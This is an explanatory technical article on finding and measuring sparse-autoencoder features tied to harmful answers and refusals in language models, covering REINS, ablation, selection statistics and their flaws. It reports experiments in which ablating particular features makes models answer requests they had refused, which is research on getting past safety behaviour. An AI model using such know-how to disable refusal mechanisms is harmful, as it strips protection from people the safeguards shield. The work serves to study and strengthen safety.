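# Harmful-Support and Refusal-Context Features in Sparse Autoencoders

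## Sparse autoencoder features and how their activity is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It converts the model's state, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, into a much longer list of features, of which all but a few are zero. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a particular bridge, sarcasm or an error in code. Safety researchers look for the features that are active when a model answers a harmful request or declines one. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls features that help produce a harmful answer "harmful support" and features that are active when a model declines "refusal context".

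It is easy to label a feature "harmful-support" or "refusal-context" too early. A feature that is active on a request for help with fraud may help the model recognise the request as harmful and refuse it, or it may help the model answer. The text is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires experiments on the model. Interpreting those experiments takes some knowledge of what an SAE computes and what a feature's "activity" means.

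### Tokens, the residual stream and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The model keeps a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as holding, at any layer, everything the model has computed about the token so far. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

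Many neurons, the individual hidden units inside an MLP, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no visible connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This makes it hard to find meaning in single neurons, although they are the natural place to look for it.

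The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. For example, three concepts can be represented in two dimensions by arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present, projecting the state onto the arrows gives 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two, and discarding negative values recovers the right answer. If two concepts are present, each gives only 0.5. The scheme therefore depends on concepts rarely occurring together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists sparse features and tolerance for some interference as its conditions. A single neuron or coordinate overlaps with several of these directions, which would explain why one neuron can respond to both cats and cars.

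Superposition in language models is still a hypothesis, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describes it as one. It faced a serious challenge in late 2026. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits of one open model that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in each of 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times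 as many as the smallest.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. An automated description of the texts on which the neuron is active does not mention John. For neurons as well as SAE features, what activates a unit is a separate fact from how the unit affects the output. The difficulty with "harmful support" would therefore remain even if neurons replaced SAE features as the preferred unit.

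### What the SAE computes

If concepts are directions, one can try to recover them by looking for a large set of directions such that every state is roughly a sum of a few. Let h be the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. The SAE computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a function f that leaves most entries at zero. The result z has one entry per feature, and that entry is the feature's activation on this token. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild h. If only features 12 and 907 are active, at 5.0 and 1.5, then ĥ is 5.0 times column 12 of W_dec, plus 1.5 times column 907, plus the constant b_dec. Each feature thus has an encoder row, which governs when it is active, and a decoder column, the direction it adds to the state. (A related network,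 the transcoder, imitates what a layer computes where an SAE rebuilds a state.)

Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the true state and the rebuilt one, averaged over many tokens. It does not specify which concepts the SAE should find. Without a further constraint, the SAE could rebuild h perfectly with thousands of features active at once, which would be no easier to read than h itself. Sparsity comes from the choice of f and of the loss, and three versions are common.

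The older version uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds to the loss a penalty λ Σ z_i that grows with total activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the penalty pushes all positive activations toward zero, including those of features that should be strongly active. They instead used TopK, which keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction loss alone, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly.

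TopK gives a comma the same number of features as a dense technical term. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead fixes the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. With k = 2 and a batch of two tokens, it keeps the four largest entries overall, and three of them may belong to one token. This is a problem for measurement because whether a feature counts as active on a token would depend on the other tokens in the batch. The usual remedy, shown in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is to replace the batch selection after training with a fixed threshold estimated from the training runs. A feature is then active whenever its value exceeds the threshold.

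The reconstruction is never exact, and the remainder, h − ĥ, is called the error term. It can affect the model's predictions more than its size suggests. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's state at one layer with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale where deleting the state scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%. Yet the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Part of what produces a harmful answer or a refusal may lie in the error term, and inspecting features would miss it.

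Some features also end up dead, usually defined as never being active over 10 million tokens. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, about 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, and 65% in the one with 34 million. TopK SAEs can also produce dead features, because a feature outside the top k receives no training signal and so has little chance of becoming active again. To counter this, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead.

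### One model in numbers

Ding and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer of Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open model with 32 layers and a 2,560-dimensional residual stream. Each SAE has 20,480 features, eight times the width of the residual stream. BatchTopK with k = 128 keeps an average of about 128 of them active per token, or 0.6%. The 32 SAEs have 655,360 features in total, of which around 4,100 are active for each token. The two matrices of each SAE contain about 105 million parameters, and all 32 SAEs together contain about 3.4 billion, nearly as many as the model itself.

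On average, these SAEs left 10.98% of the variance in the states unexplained, and 0.60% of their features (roughly 3,900) were dead. Training used 350 million tokens per layer, about a seventh from two collections of safety data and the rest from a general corpus.

The researchers chose to use 20,480 features. An SAE trained on the same layer with half as many features, or fifty times as many, would produce a different list. The SAEs for GPT-2 in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) are about 43 times as wide as the model's residual stream, and those for a Gemma model are about 7 times as wide.

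### Measuring a feature's activity

Suppose a model writes the four tokens "I", "cannot", "help" and "you", and that three features have the following activations. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | I | cannot | help | you | Mean | Mean of non-zero values | Maximum | Share of tokens active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
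| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Features A and B have the same mean activation over all tokens, but A peaks on "cannot" while B is weakly active on nearly every token, as a feature for ordinary English prose might be. Their maximum activations differ, and so do the means of their non-zero activations. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the mean of the non-zero values as the activation mean. A reader who takes that figure for a mean over all tokens will greatly overestimate how active a rare feature is on typical text.

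A feature's mean activation also depends on which tokens are included. If the four tokens follow a twelve-token request on which A is inactive, A's mean over all sixteen tokens is 0.5 instead of 2, while its maximum stays at 6. Studies that average over only the answer can therefore rank the same features quite differently from studies that average over the request and answer together.

Firing frequency is the share of tokens, or of whole prompts, on which a feature's activation is above zero. If we add four more prompts of four tokens each, with A inactive on all of them and C active on one token in one of them, both features are active on 2 of 20 tokens, or 10%. Per prompt, A is active in 1 of 5 and C in 2 of 5. The gap between per-token and per-prompt frequency widens as prompts get longer. An average feature in the Qwen SAEs is active on 0.6% of tokens, and if those tokens fell at random,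 it would be active in about 71% of 200-token prompts. Real features cluster by topic, so the true figure will usually be lower, but a high per-prompt frequency is weak evidence of anything unless the prompt length is known.

A count of everything above zero also gives a faint activation the same weight as a strong one. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade how well about 1,000 activations for each of four features matched the feature's proposed meaning. Strong activations matched consistently, but weak ones matched less reliably. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. An activation of 6 also doesn't mean the same thing in every SAE, because halving a feature's activation and doubling the length of its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply each activation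 by the length of the feature's decoder column before reporting it.

### Refusal, ablation and steering

Ding and colleagues count an output as a refusal only if it is coherent and explicitly declines the request. They put empty, repetitive or contradictory text in a separate class called collapse. The distinction matters because an intervention that makes a model produce such text will also lower its rate of harmful answers.

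A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and preferred answers, which usually includes declining harmful requests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes this later phase as the main stage at which a model's behaviour takes shape. Base models can write refusals because their training text contains some, but a feature found in a base model may have more to do with text about refusing than with a learned habit of refusing.

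Ablation means setting a feature's activation to zero and comparing the model's output with and without the feature. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* does this by subtracting the feature's contribution (its activation times its decoder column) from the original state, which leaves the error term in place. Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction instead would also remove the error term, mixing the effect of that removal with the effect of ablating the feature.

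Steering means raising or lowering chosen activations while the model generates, in order to change its behaviour. Ablation uses some of the same arithmetic, but researchers use it to learn what a feature does. A successful steering experiment is also evidence about the feature.

### What the two names claim

Templeton and colleagues set out to establish both specificity and influence on behaviour for any feature. A feature is specific if the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. It influences behaviour if changing its activation changes the output in a way that fits the concept. They also warned against concluding much from the existence of a feature for deception, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

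Strictly, "refusal-context" means that the texts on which a feature is most active are refusals or safety language, which one can check without intervening on the model. "Harmful-support" is a claim about the feature's effect on the output. More of the feature should make a harmful continuation more probable, and less of it should make one less probable. Two features could each be active in nine out of ten harmful prompts, with equal means and equal maxima, yet ablating the first could make harmful answers rarer while ablating the second made them more common, because the model had been using the second to detect harm. The second would then be a harm-recognition feature, but none of the measurements in the table above would distinguish it from the first.

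A record of a feature's activity can provide much of the evidence needed to call it a refusal-context feature. To call it a harmful-support feature, researchers have to intervene on it and show that the effect is larger than that of ablating an arbitrary feature of similar strength, and that the model's answers are still coherent. Even then, the name would apply only to one feature in one SAE on the prompts tested. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes.

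## Selecting features by how often and how strongly they activate

Ablation is the direct way to learn what a feature does, but it is slow. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) needed about twelve minutes on one high-end GPU to ablate a single feature of Qwen3-8B on up to 100 prompts. The sparse autoencoders for that model have about 5.9 million features, so testing them all would take one GPU about 135 years, while testing 50 takes ten hours. Researchers therefore shorten the list first, using statistics computed from activations alone. The choice of statistic matters a great deal because researchers won't ablate the features that this first step excludes.

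### Features active during one refusal

The simplest selection rule uses a single refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) asked Phi-3 Mini, a small instruction-tuned model, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. From their SAE's 24,576 features, they kept those active on at least two tokens of the model's refusal. This left fewer than 100 candidates (52 according to the appendix). They assumed that a few features account for most of the refusal and that these would be among the candidates. They did not rely on written descriptions of the features because earlier work had found that such descriptions often fail to predict the effect of changing a feature.

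They then raised each of the 52 features in turn while the model responded to 250 requests from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Without intervention, the model refused 57.52% of the unsafe requests. Raising 13 of the 52 features increased this rate, with the best candidate bringing it to 97%.

The count of 13 features that increase refusal is probably too high. The starting rate fits 65 refusals out of 113 unsafe prompts, so one prompt changes it by almost one percentage point. Four of the 13 features are listed at 58%, which after rounding differs from the starting rate by at most one prompt, so only nine show a visible increase. The other 39 candidates lowered the refusal rate, some by a single prompt and one, a feature for philosophy, to 34%. At least in this test, most features that are active during a refusal therefore do not strengthen refusal when raised. This is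 unsurprising, since a refusal is also polite English about some subject and activates features for politeness, English and that subject too.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the method to two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Their example pairs a request for help hacking into a computer with a one-sentence refusal, and they look only at the refusal's tokens. The main text describes combining how often a feature is active across those tokens with how strongly it activates. The appendix gives a specific rule only for the count, requiring a feature to be active on at least five tokens. The researchers then tried every feature that passed and kept the most effective one. It is unclear how much activation strength affected the choice.

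The two thresholds tend to select different features. The refusal used by He and colleagues has about 14 tokens, so five tokens is more than a third of it. A feature that activates strongly on "sorry" and "cannot" and nowhere else would pass a two-token threshold but fail a five-token one, even though it might be the feature a researcher wants.

A single text is also not enough to tell whether a feature responds to a concept or to the words that express it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a Llama 3.1 feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" that also activates on "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff". Similarly, a feature that responds to the word "sorry" would look like a refusal feature in any refusal that contains that word. Testing it on a sentence that isn't a refusal, such as "I'm sorry for your loss",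 would show the difference.

### Ranking by frequency or by strength

Instead of setting a threshold, researchers can rank features by the number of tokens on which they activate or by their strongest activation. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Breaking Bad Tokens* to find features for toxic language. They ran a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. From each layer they studied, they took the top ten features by number of active tokens and the top five by strongest activation. They then discarded features whose automatic descriptions looked irrelevant, which left three to eight for each ranking method.

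Selecting features by frequency worked better than selecting them by strength. Ablating the features found by frequency lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.11 for those found by strength. The gap was larger in one of the two Gemma layers, where steering away from the best feature on the frequency list reduced toxicity to roughly 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the best feature on the strength list. In the other Gemma layer the two lists did about equally well, and in one GPT-2 layer they led to the same best feature.

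This result shouldn't be carried over to refusal, for two reasons. First, Goyal and colleagues report the best feature from each list for this kind of steering, and the frequency list had ten candidates while the strength list had five. The best of ten will tend to beat the best of five even if the two selection rules are equally good. Second, nearly every word in the test string is toxic, so a toxicity feature should be active on much of it and easy to find by counting activations. Most words in a refusal are ordinary, so counting will find features for ordinary words.

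### Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones

A second set of texts helps identify features that are active on everything. He et al. use such a contrast to choose a layer. At each layer, they average the model's states over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, subtract one average from the other, and test how the resulting directions affect refusal. One can also subtract each feature's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean on harmful ones.

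Harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, wording and possibly length, and an instruction-tuned model declines most of the harmful ones and answers most of the harmless ones. A feature for explosives chemistry, a feature for recognizing harm and a feature that is active when the model declines could therefore all activate much more on the harmful prompts. Closely matched prompts would rule out some of these candidates. For example, XSTest, a benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used for evaluation, contains safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which would rule out a feature for the word "kill".

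Swain and Dutta sort prompts by what the model did with them. They ran 86,157 prompts from the WildJailbreak data set through Gemma-2-2B and had another language model classify the responses. The result was 43,095 benign cases, 19,739 harmful requests that the model refused and 23,323 harmful requests that it answered. Their selection rules compare the refused group with the benign group, so harmfulness and refusal still vary together. Comparing refused harmful requests with answered ones would hold the first more nearly constant. It would also be a natural way to look for harmful-support features, which none of the rules above tries to find. (Ding and colleagues searched for those by attribution.)

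The labels are also imperfect. Gemma-2-2B is a base model, and its "refusals" mostly deflect or repeat the request. Ding and colleagues require an explicit statement of refusal, so they would not count these responses. Labels from two other language models matched the first judge's refusal labels in 85.6% and 91.1% of cases.

### Three features and three rankings

Suppose we have 1,000 refused prompts and 1,000 benign ones, and three features with the following invented activations.

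| Feature | Refused prompts | Benign prompts | Difference in frequency | Difference in strength | Difference in mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 690, at a mean of 10.3 | 410, at a mean of 10.0 | 28 points | 0.3 | 3,007 |
| B | 1, at 198 | none | 0.1 points | 198 | 198 |
| C | 200, at a mean of 30 | 20, at a mean of 10 | 18 points | 20 | 5,800 |

Frequency is counted per prompt, and strength is the mean activation on the prompts where the feature is active. Mass is the feature's total activation in the group, which equals its strength multiplied by the number of prompts where it is active. For feature C, mass is 200 × 30 = 6,000 on refused prompts and 20 × 10 = 200 on benign ones, a difference of 5,800.

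Each ranking puts a different feature first. Ranking by frequency favors A, although A is active on two in five benign prompts and its strength barely changes. Ranking by strength favors B, based on only one prompt. Ranking by mass favors C, which is the most plausible choice of the three because it is ten times as common and three times as strong on refused prompts as on benign ones.

Features like A and B are common in practice. When Swain and Dutta first ranked Gemma's features by the difference in frequency, the top features were active on thousands of prompts in both the refused and benign groups. One was active in 69% of refused prompts and 41% of benign ones, with a difference in strength of only 0.3. When they ranked by strength instead, the top 50 features were each active in no benign prompts and only one to three refused prompts, with activations between 150 and 215.

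In these figures, a transcoder feature counts as active on a prompt if it is among the 100 strongest, because Swain and Dutta store only those. Features that activate more weakly count as inactive, so even their measure of frequency partly reflects strength. Of Gemma's 425,984 features, only 2,301 ever reached the top 100.

### Activation mass, minimum counts and Cohen's d

Their remedy has four steps. A feature must be active on at least ten refused prompts, which removes B. Its mass on refused prompts must exceed its mass on benign prompts. The ratio of the two masses must be at least 1.5. The last step ranks the remaining features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are, and keeps the top 50:

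d = (mean on refused prompts − mean on benign prompts) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of activations within a group. If C's activations have a spread of 10 in both groups, its d is (30 − 10) / 10 = 2. If A's have a spread of 5, its d is 0.3 / 5 = 0.06. Dividing by the spread lowers d for features whose high average comes from a few extreme prompts. B has no d because a single value has no spread.

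On Gemma, the minimum count removed the most features. It reduced 2,301 features to 149, because about 94% of them had appeared on fewer than ten refused prompts. The mass difference removed two more and the ratio another 40, which left 107. On Qwen3-8B, the same steps reduced 35,831 features to 3,015, then 1,670, then 1,080, and finally 50. Both runs took less than a minute.

The ratio is a weaker safeguard against general-purpose features than it appears. Feature A has masses of 7,107 and 4,100, a ratio of 1.73, so it passes. Only the ranking by Cohen's d puts it below feature C.

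Selecting by Cohen's d can also reject useful features. Swain and Dutta define both means over only the prompts on which the feature is active, so d does not measure how often it activates. A feature that is active at strength 10 on 900 of the refused prompts and on 10 of the benign ones would separate the groups far better than C does, with a mass difference of 8,900. But its mean would be 10 in both groups, so its d would be zero. The final step keeps only features with a d above zero, so it would discard this feature even though it is the best refusal detector in the example.

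Mass also depends on how many prompts each group contains. The WildJailbreak run had 2.18 times as many benign prompts as refused ones. If mass is the sum of activations, as in the formula, a feature equally active on both kinds of prompt has more than twice as much mass on the benign side. To pass the ratio test, a feature would need to be about 3.3 times as active per refused prompt as per benign prompt. Dividing each mass by the number of prompts in its group would fix this.

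Some reported results seem inconsistent with the formulas. The feature with rates of 69% and 41% is among the final 50, although it would have more mass on benign prompts than on refused ones unless its activations were very small. Thirteen features had shown a causal effect in earlier experiments, and six of them were slightly stronger on benign prompts. That should give those six a negative d, but Swain and Dutta report that all 13 passed the filter. Perhaps the earlier and later runs used different statistics. Anyone reusing the method would need to check this first.

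The choice of thresholds matters less. When Swain and Dutta varied them on three other models, the order of the features that remained did not change. The lists overlapped by at least 79% for two of the models and at least 54% for the third, with the lowest overlap at ten times the normal minimum count. They repeated the search with prompts from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. Of the 39 features that this search found and ablation confirmed in Gemma-3-4B-IT, 33 were also on the WildJailbreak list.

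### Separation and causal importance

Swain and Dutta test the filter's candidates by ablating each one and measuring what they call safety criticality, the share of refused prompts that the model answers once the feature is ablated. On Gemma, 47 of the 50 candidates changed at least one refusal, and all 47 had a criticality of at least 0.2. Before crediting the filter with this result, one would also want to know how often ablating the features it rejected has the same effect.

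Within the list, Cohen's d did not predict criticality. The candidate ranked 41st had a d of only 0.061 but a criticality of 0.79, nearly the highest. The one ranked 49th had a d of 0.036 and a criticality of 0.65. Swain and Dutta conclude that how well a feature separates the two groups is a different property from how much it matters for refusal, and that d should be used only to propose candidates.

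This conclusion is sensible, though the published numbers support it more clearly for Qwen3-8B than for Gemma. The rank correlation between d and criticality is about zero across the ten Qwen3-8B features for which both are listed, but about 0.7 across the ten Gemma features with the highest criticality. The Gemma figure does not show that d works, because ten features are few and the most critical ones are not a fair sample of the 50. It does suggest that two striking exceptions are not enough to settle whether d works.

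The feature with rates of 69% and 41% has the highest criticality of any Gemma candidate in the final list, 0.81. This is the more surprising result because Swain and Dutta present it as a general-purpose feature that the method should have avoided, their example of what goes wrong when one ranks by frequency. Refusal can thus depend on a feature that is also active on many benign prompts. In another set of ten Gemma features, however, the one with the broadest coverage had the lowest criticality, 0.49. How widely a feature is active therefore seems to be poor evidence of whether refusal depends on it.

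### Thousands of tests at once

The more features a researcher tests, the more will look relevant by chance. Each of Ding and colleagues' SAEs has 20,480 features. If none were related to refusal, and a researcher tested each for a difference between refused and benign prompts at the usual 5% level, about 1,000 would pass. If 100 features really differed and the test found them all, about nine in ten that passed would still be false discoveries.

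Small values of Cohen's d are especially likely to arise by chance. The candidate ranked 49th has a d of 0.036, which would need about 6,000 active prompts in each group to be significant at the 5% level in a single test. Choosing the top 50 from many features requires even more.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the labels. One then trains a single classifier on the originals and the copies together and computes, for each feature j,

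W_j = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

An irrelevant feature has no advantage over its copy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive scores are due to chance. The method selects all features with a W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

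if the target is a false discovery rate of 10%.

Enkhbayar tried this on 4,096 sentences from positive and negative film reviews, using an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Of 512 features, 129 passed at a threshold of 0.158. Under the formula, at most 11 features could have scored −0.158 or lower.

The method needed more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar began with the 512 features with the highest mean activation out of 32,768, which may already have removed rare but informative features. The copies come from a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative, so the guaranteed 10% limit depends on how good this approximation is. Enkhbayar also describes the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlation. This overstates the result, because a feature may miss the threshold only because there is too little data. A feature that passes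 is associated with the label, but the model may not use it. For refusal, the method could replace an arbitrary cutoff such as "the top 50", but ablation would still be needed to test whether the model uses the selected features.

### Features that are active almost everywhere

A feature that is active on more than 90% of tokens passes any rule that only counts active tokens. It would be active on about 13 of the 14 tokens in He and colleagues' refusal, far above the required five. Even a feature that is active on a random half of all tokens would have a 91% chance of passing. A researcher who sorts features by frequency on a single text will find such features at the top, whatever the text is about.

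Comparing the text with harmless text removes most features that are common in all kinds of text, because their frequency is about the same in both. Another option is a ceiling, which excludes any feature that is active on more than some share of ordinary text. However, a ceiling can exclude useful features, because a feature that is nearly always active can still carry information in how strongly it is active. In the sentiment experiment, the highest-scoring feature was active on 74% of the sentences, while the third-highest was active on 5%.

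### Very large activations on the first token

A separate problem arises at the first token of a text, where many language models produce very large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, largely regardless of the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the states in the middle layers of the ten models they studied, which they attribute to these values.

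An SAE has to reconstruct these values, so some of its features become extremely active on the first token. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3,000 there and zero everywhere else. Its mean over a 100-token prompt is 30, three times that of a feature with an activation of 10 on every token. If refused prompts average 50 tokens and benign ones 100, the first-token feature will average about 60 on refused prompts and 30 on benign ones. It would look like a strong refusal feature only because the refused prompts are shorter. O'Brien and colleagues and He and colleagues avoid the prompt's first token by counting only the tokens of the answer. A rule that averages over the whole prompt, like Swain and Dutta's, can have this problem unless it excludes that token.

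Leaving out the first position is not always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing so reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7%, because large values also occur at other positions.

The features that rebuild this direction are also partly arbitrary, because many combinations work equally well and each training run produces its own. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 states from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. So ranking by ablation can favour features that exist only in one SAE, even though it sounds safer than ranking by activation.

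Two corrections worked. The first leaves features that point along the dominant direction out of the ranking. The second removes that direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this second correction raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Recurrence also depends on the type of SAE. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% of the top 50 recurred when the SAE used ReLU and a penalty on total activation, but only 33% did with BatchTopK, the type that Ding and colleagues trained on a newer Qwen model.

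## How the harmful-support and refusal-context roles were defined and counted

Ding and colleagues use two lists of features, each with its own score. Their steering method, REINS, sets harmful-support features to zero while the model writes and raises refusal features at the start of the answer. REINS selects the harmful-support features separately for each prompt, using an estimate of how much each feature contributes to the model's answer. The researchers selected the refusal features once, mainly from activations, and kept them fixed. They then examined the text that activates the harmful-support features REINS had selected most often and found that most of it was harmful, which they take as evidence that the features play the intended role.

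The prompts come from GUISE, a data set of 900 harmful requests presented as plausible tasks, such as writing a screenplay or testing a company's security. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same subject. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model, wrote the requests and rewrote those that failed to get a harmful answer from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which ended up answering 90.3% of them harmfully. The researchers used 600 prompts to choose features and settings, and the other 300 for evaluation.

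### Attribution to the start of the answer

To score features for a prompt, REINS first lets the model answer without any intervention. It keeps the opening of the answer up to the first sentence or line break, or the first 32 tokens if no break comes sooner. From this opening it keeps only the words that also occur in the prompt, leaving out common words such as "the" and "to". The remaining words, w_1 to w_n, are the target. (If the opening and the prompt share no such words, the target is every less common word in the opening, and failing that the whole opening.)

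The score starts from the log probability of the target, given the prompt x:

J = Σ_r log p(w_r | x, w_1, …, w_{r−1})

A feature's attribution is its activation times the gradient of J, summed over tokens:

A = Σ_t z_t × ∂J/∂z_t

The gradient is the rate at which J changes with the activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on one token, where the gradient is 0.3, and an activation of 2 on another, where the gradient is −0.1. Its attribution is (4 × 0.3) + (2 × −0.1) = 1.0. Ablating the feature should lower J by about 1.0, which would cut the target's probability to 37% of its earlier value. REINS discards every feature whose attribution is zero or negative.

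This is a linear estimate from the model's current state, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) warns that a component with a positive attribution can have a negative effect when one intervenes on it. The estimate still seems to work well for single features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared such estimates with ablations in four model-SAE pairs. Among ablations that had any effect, the estimate had the right sign 91–97% of the time.

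Their test was easier than REINS's task. They measured the probability of a short factual answer, such as "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and ablated one feature at a time. REINS scores a string of words and then ablates 12 features together (eight in the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base). The effect of ablating 12 features together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. If two features have the same function, ablating either one alone may change little, while ablating both changes a lot.

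The target string can also be text that the model would almost never write. If an answer opens with "The campaign should first contact local donors" and the prompt contains "campaign" and "donors", the target is "campaign donors". As the formula is written, J is the log probability that the model would write exactly those two words straight after the prompt. The attributions then describe support for a list of keywords, and only indirectly for the sentence the model wrote.

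The procedure, as described, also does not check that the answer is harmful. Without intervention, the 4B model refuses 3.7% of the GUISE evaluation prompts and answers another 5.7% harmlessly. So for roughly one prompt in ten, the "harmful-support" features support a refusal or a harmless answer.

### Layer depth and context labels

REINS multiplies each positive attribution by a weight:

weight = (0.25 + 1.10ρ) × min(ω, ν)

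Here ρ is the depth of the feature's layer, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. The factor ω depends on the feature's activating contexts, and the refusal score uses a similar factor with different values.

| Activating contexts | Factor in the harmful-support score | Factor in the refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or safety language | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| Formatting | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Harmful content | 1.25, capped at 1.0 | 0.20 |
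| Anything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The cap comes from ν, a separate penalty for features that deal with the mechanics of producing text. In the 2B model, ν is 0.35 for these features and 1.0 for all others, while in the 4B model it is 1.0 for every feature. The formula takes the smaller of ω and ν, so the 1.25 never has any effect, and a feature with harmful contexts gets the same factor as one with no particular label.

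Ding and colleagues discount refusal-context features because setting them to zero would weaken the refusals that REINS is meant to produce. That makes sense for a steering method, but it means attribution alone doesn't determine which features are listed as harmful-support. At equal depth, a feature with refusal contexts needs 6.7 times the attribution of one with harmful contexts to rank equally. Depth matters less, with the weight rising from about 0.75 to 1.35 across the layers that remain after REINS excludes the early ones, which make up just under half of the 4B model's layers.

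A feature might be active both on harmful requests and on the refusals that follow them, as one would expect of some harm-recognition features. The harmful-support score gives refusal language precedence over harmful content, so it assigns this feature a factor of 0.15. The refusal score reverses this order and assigns it 0.20. REINS is therefore likely to leave such a feature off both lists, even if the feature strongly affects whether the model refuses.

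### The refusal score

For the refusal list, Ding and colleagues combined four refusal instructions with four fixed refusals to make 16 pairs. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of the refusals. They did the same for 16 neutral instructions and answers, and for the answers the model had given to harmful calibration prompts without intervention. A feature's margin is

Δ = mean on refusals − the larger of (mean on neutral answers, mean on harmful answers)

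Here are five features with invented activations.

| Feature | Refusals | Neutral answers | Harmful answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| E | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

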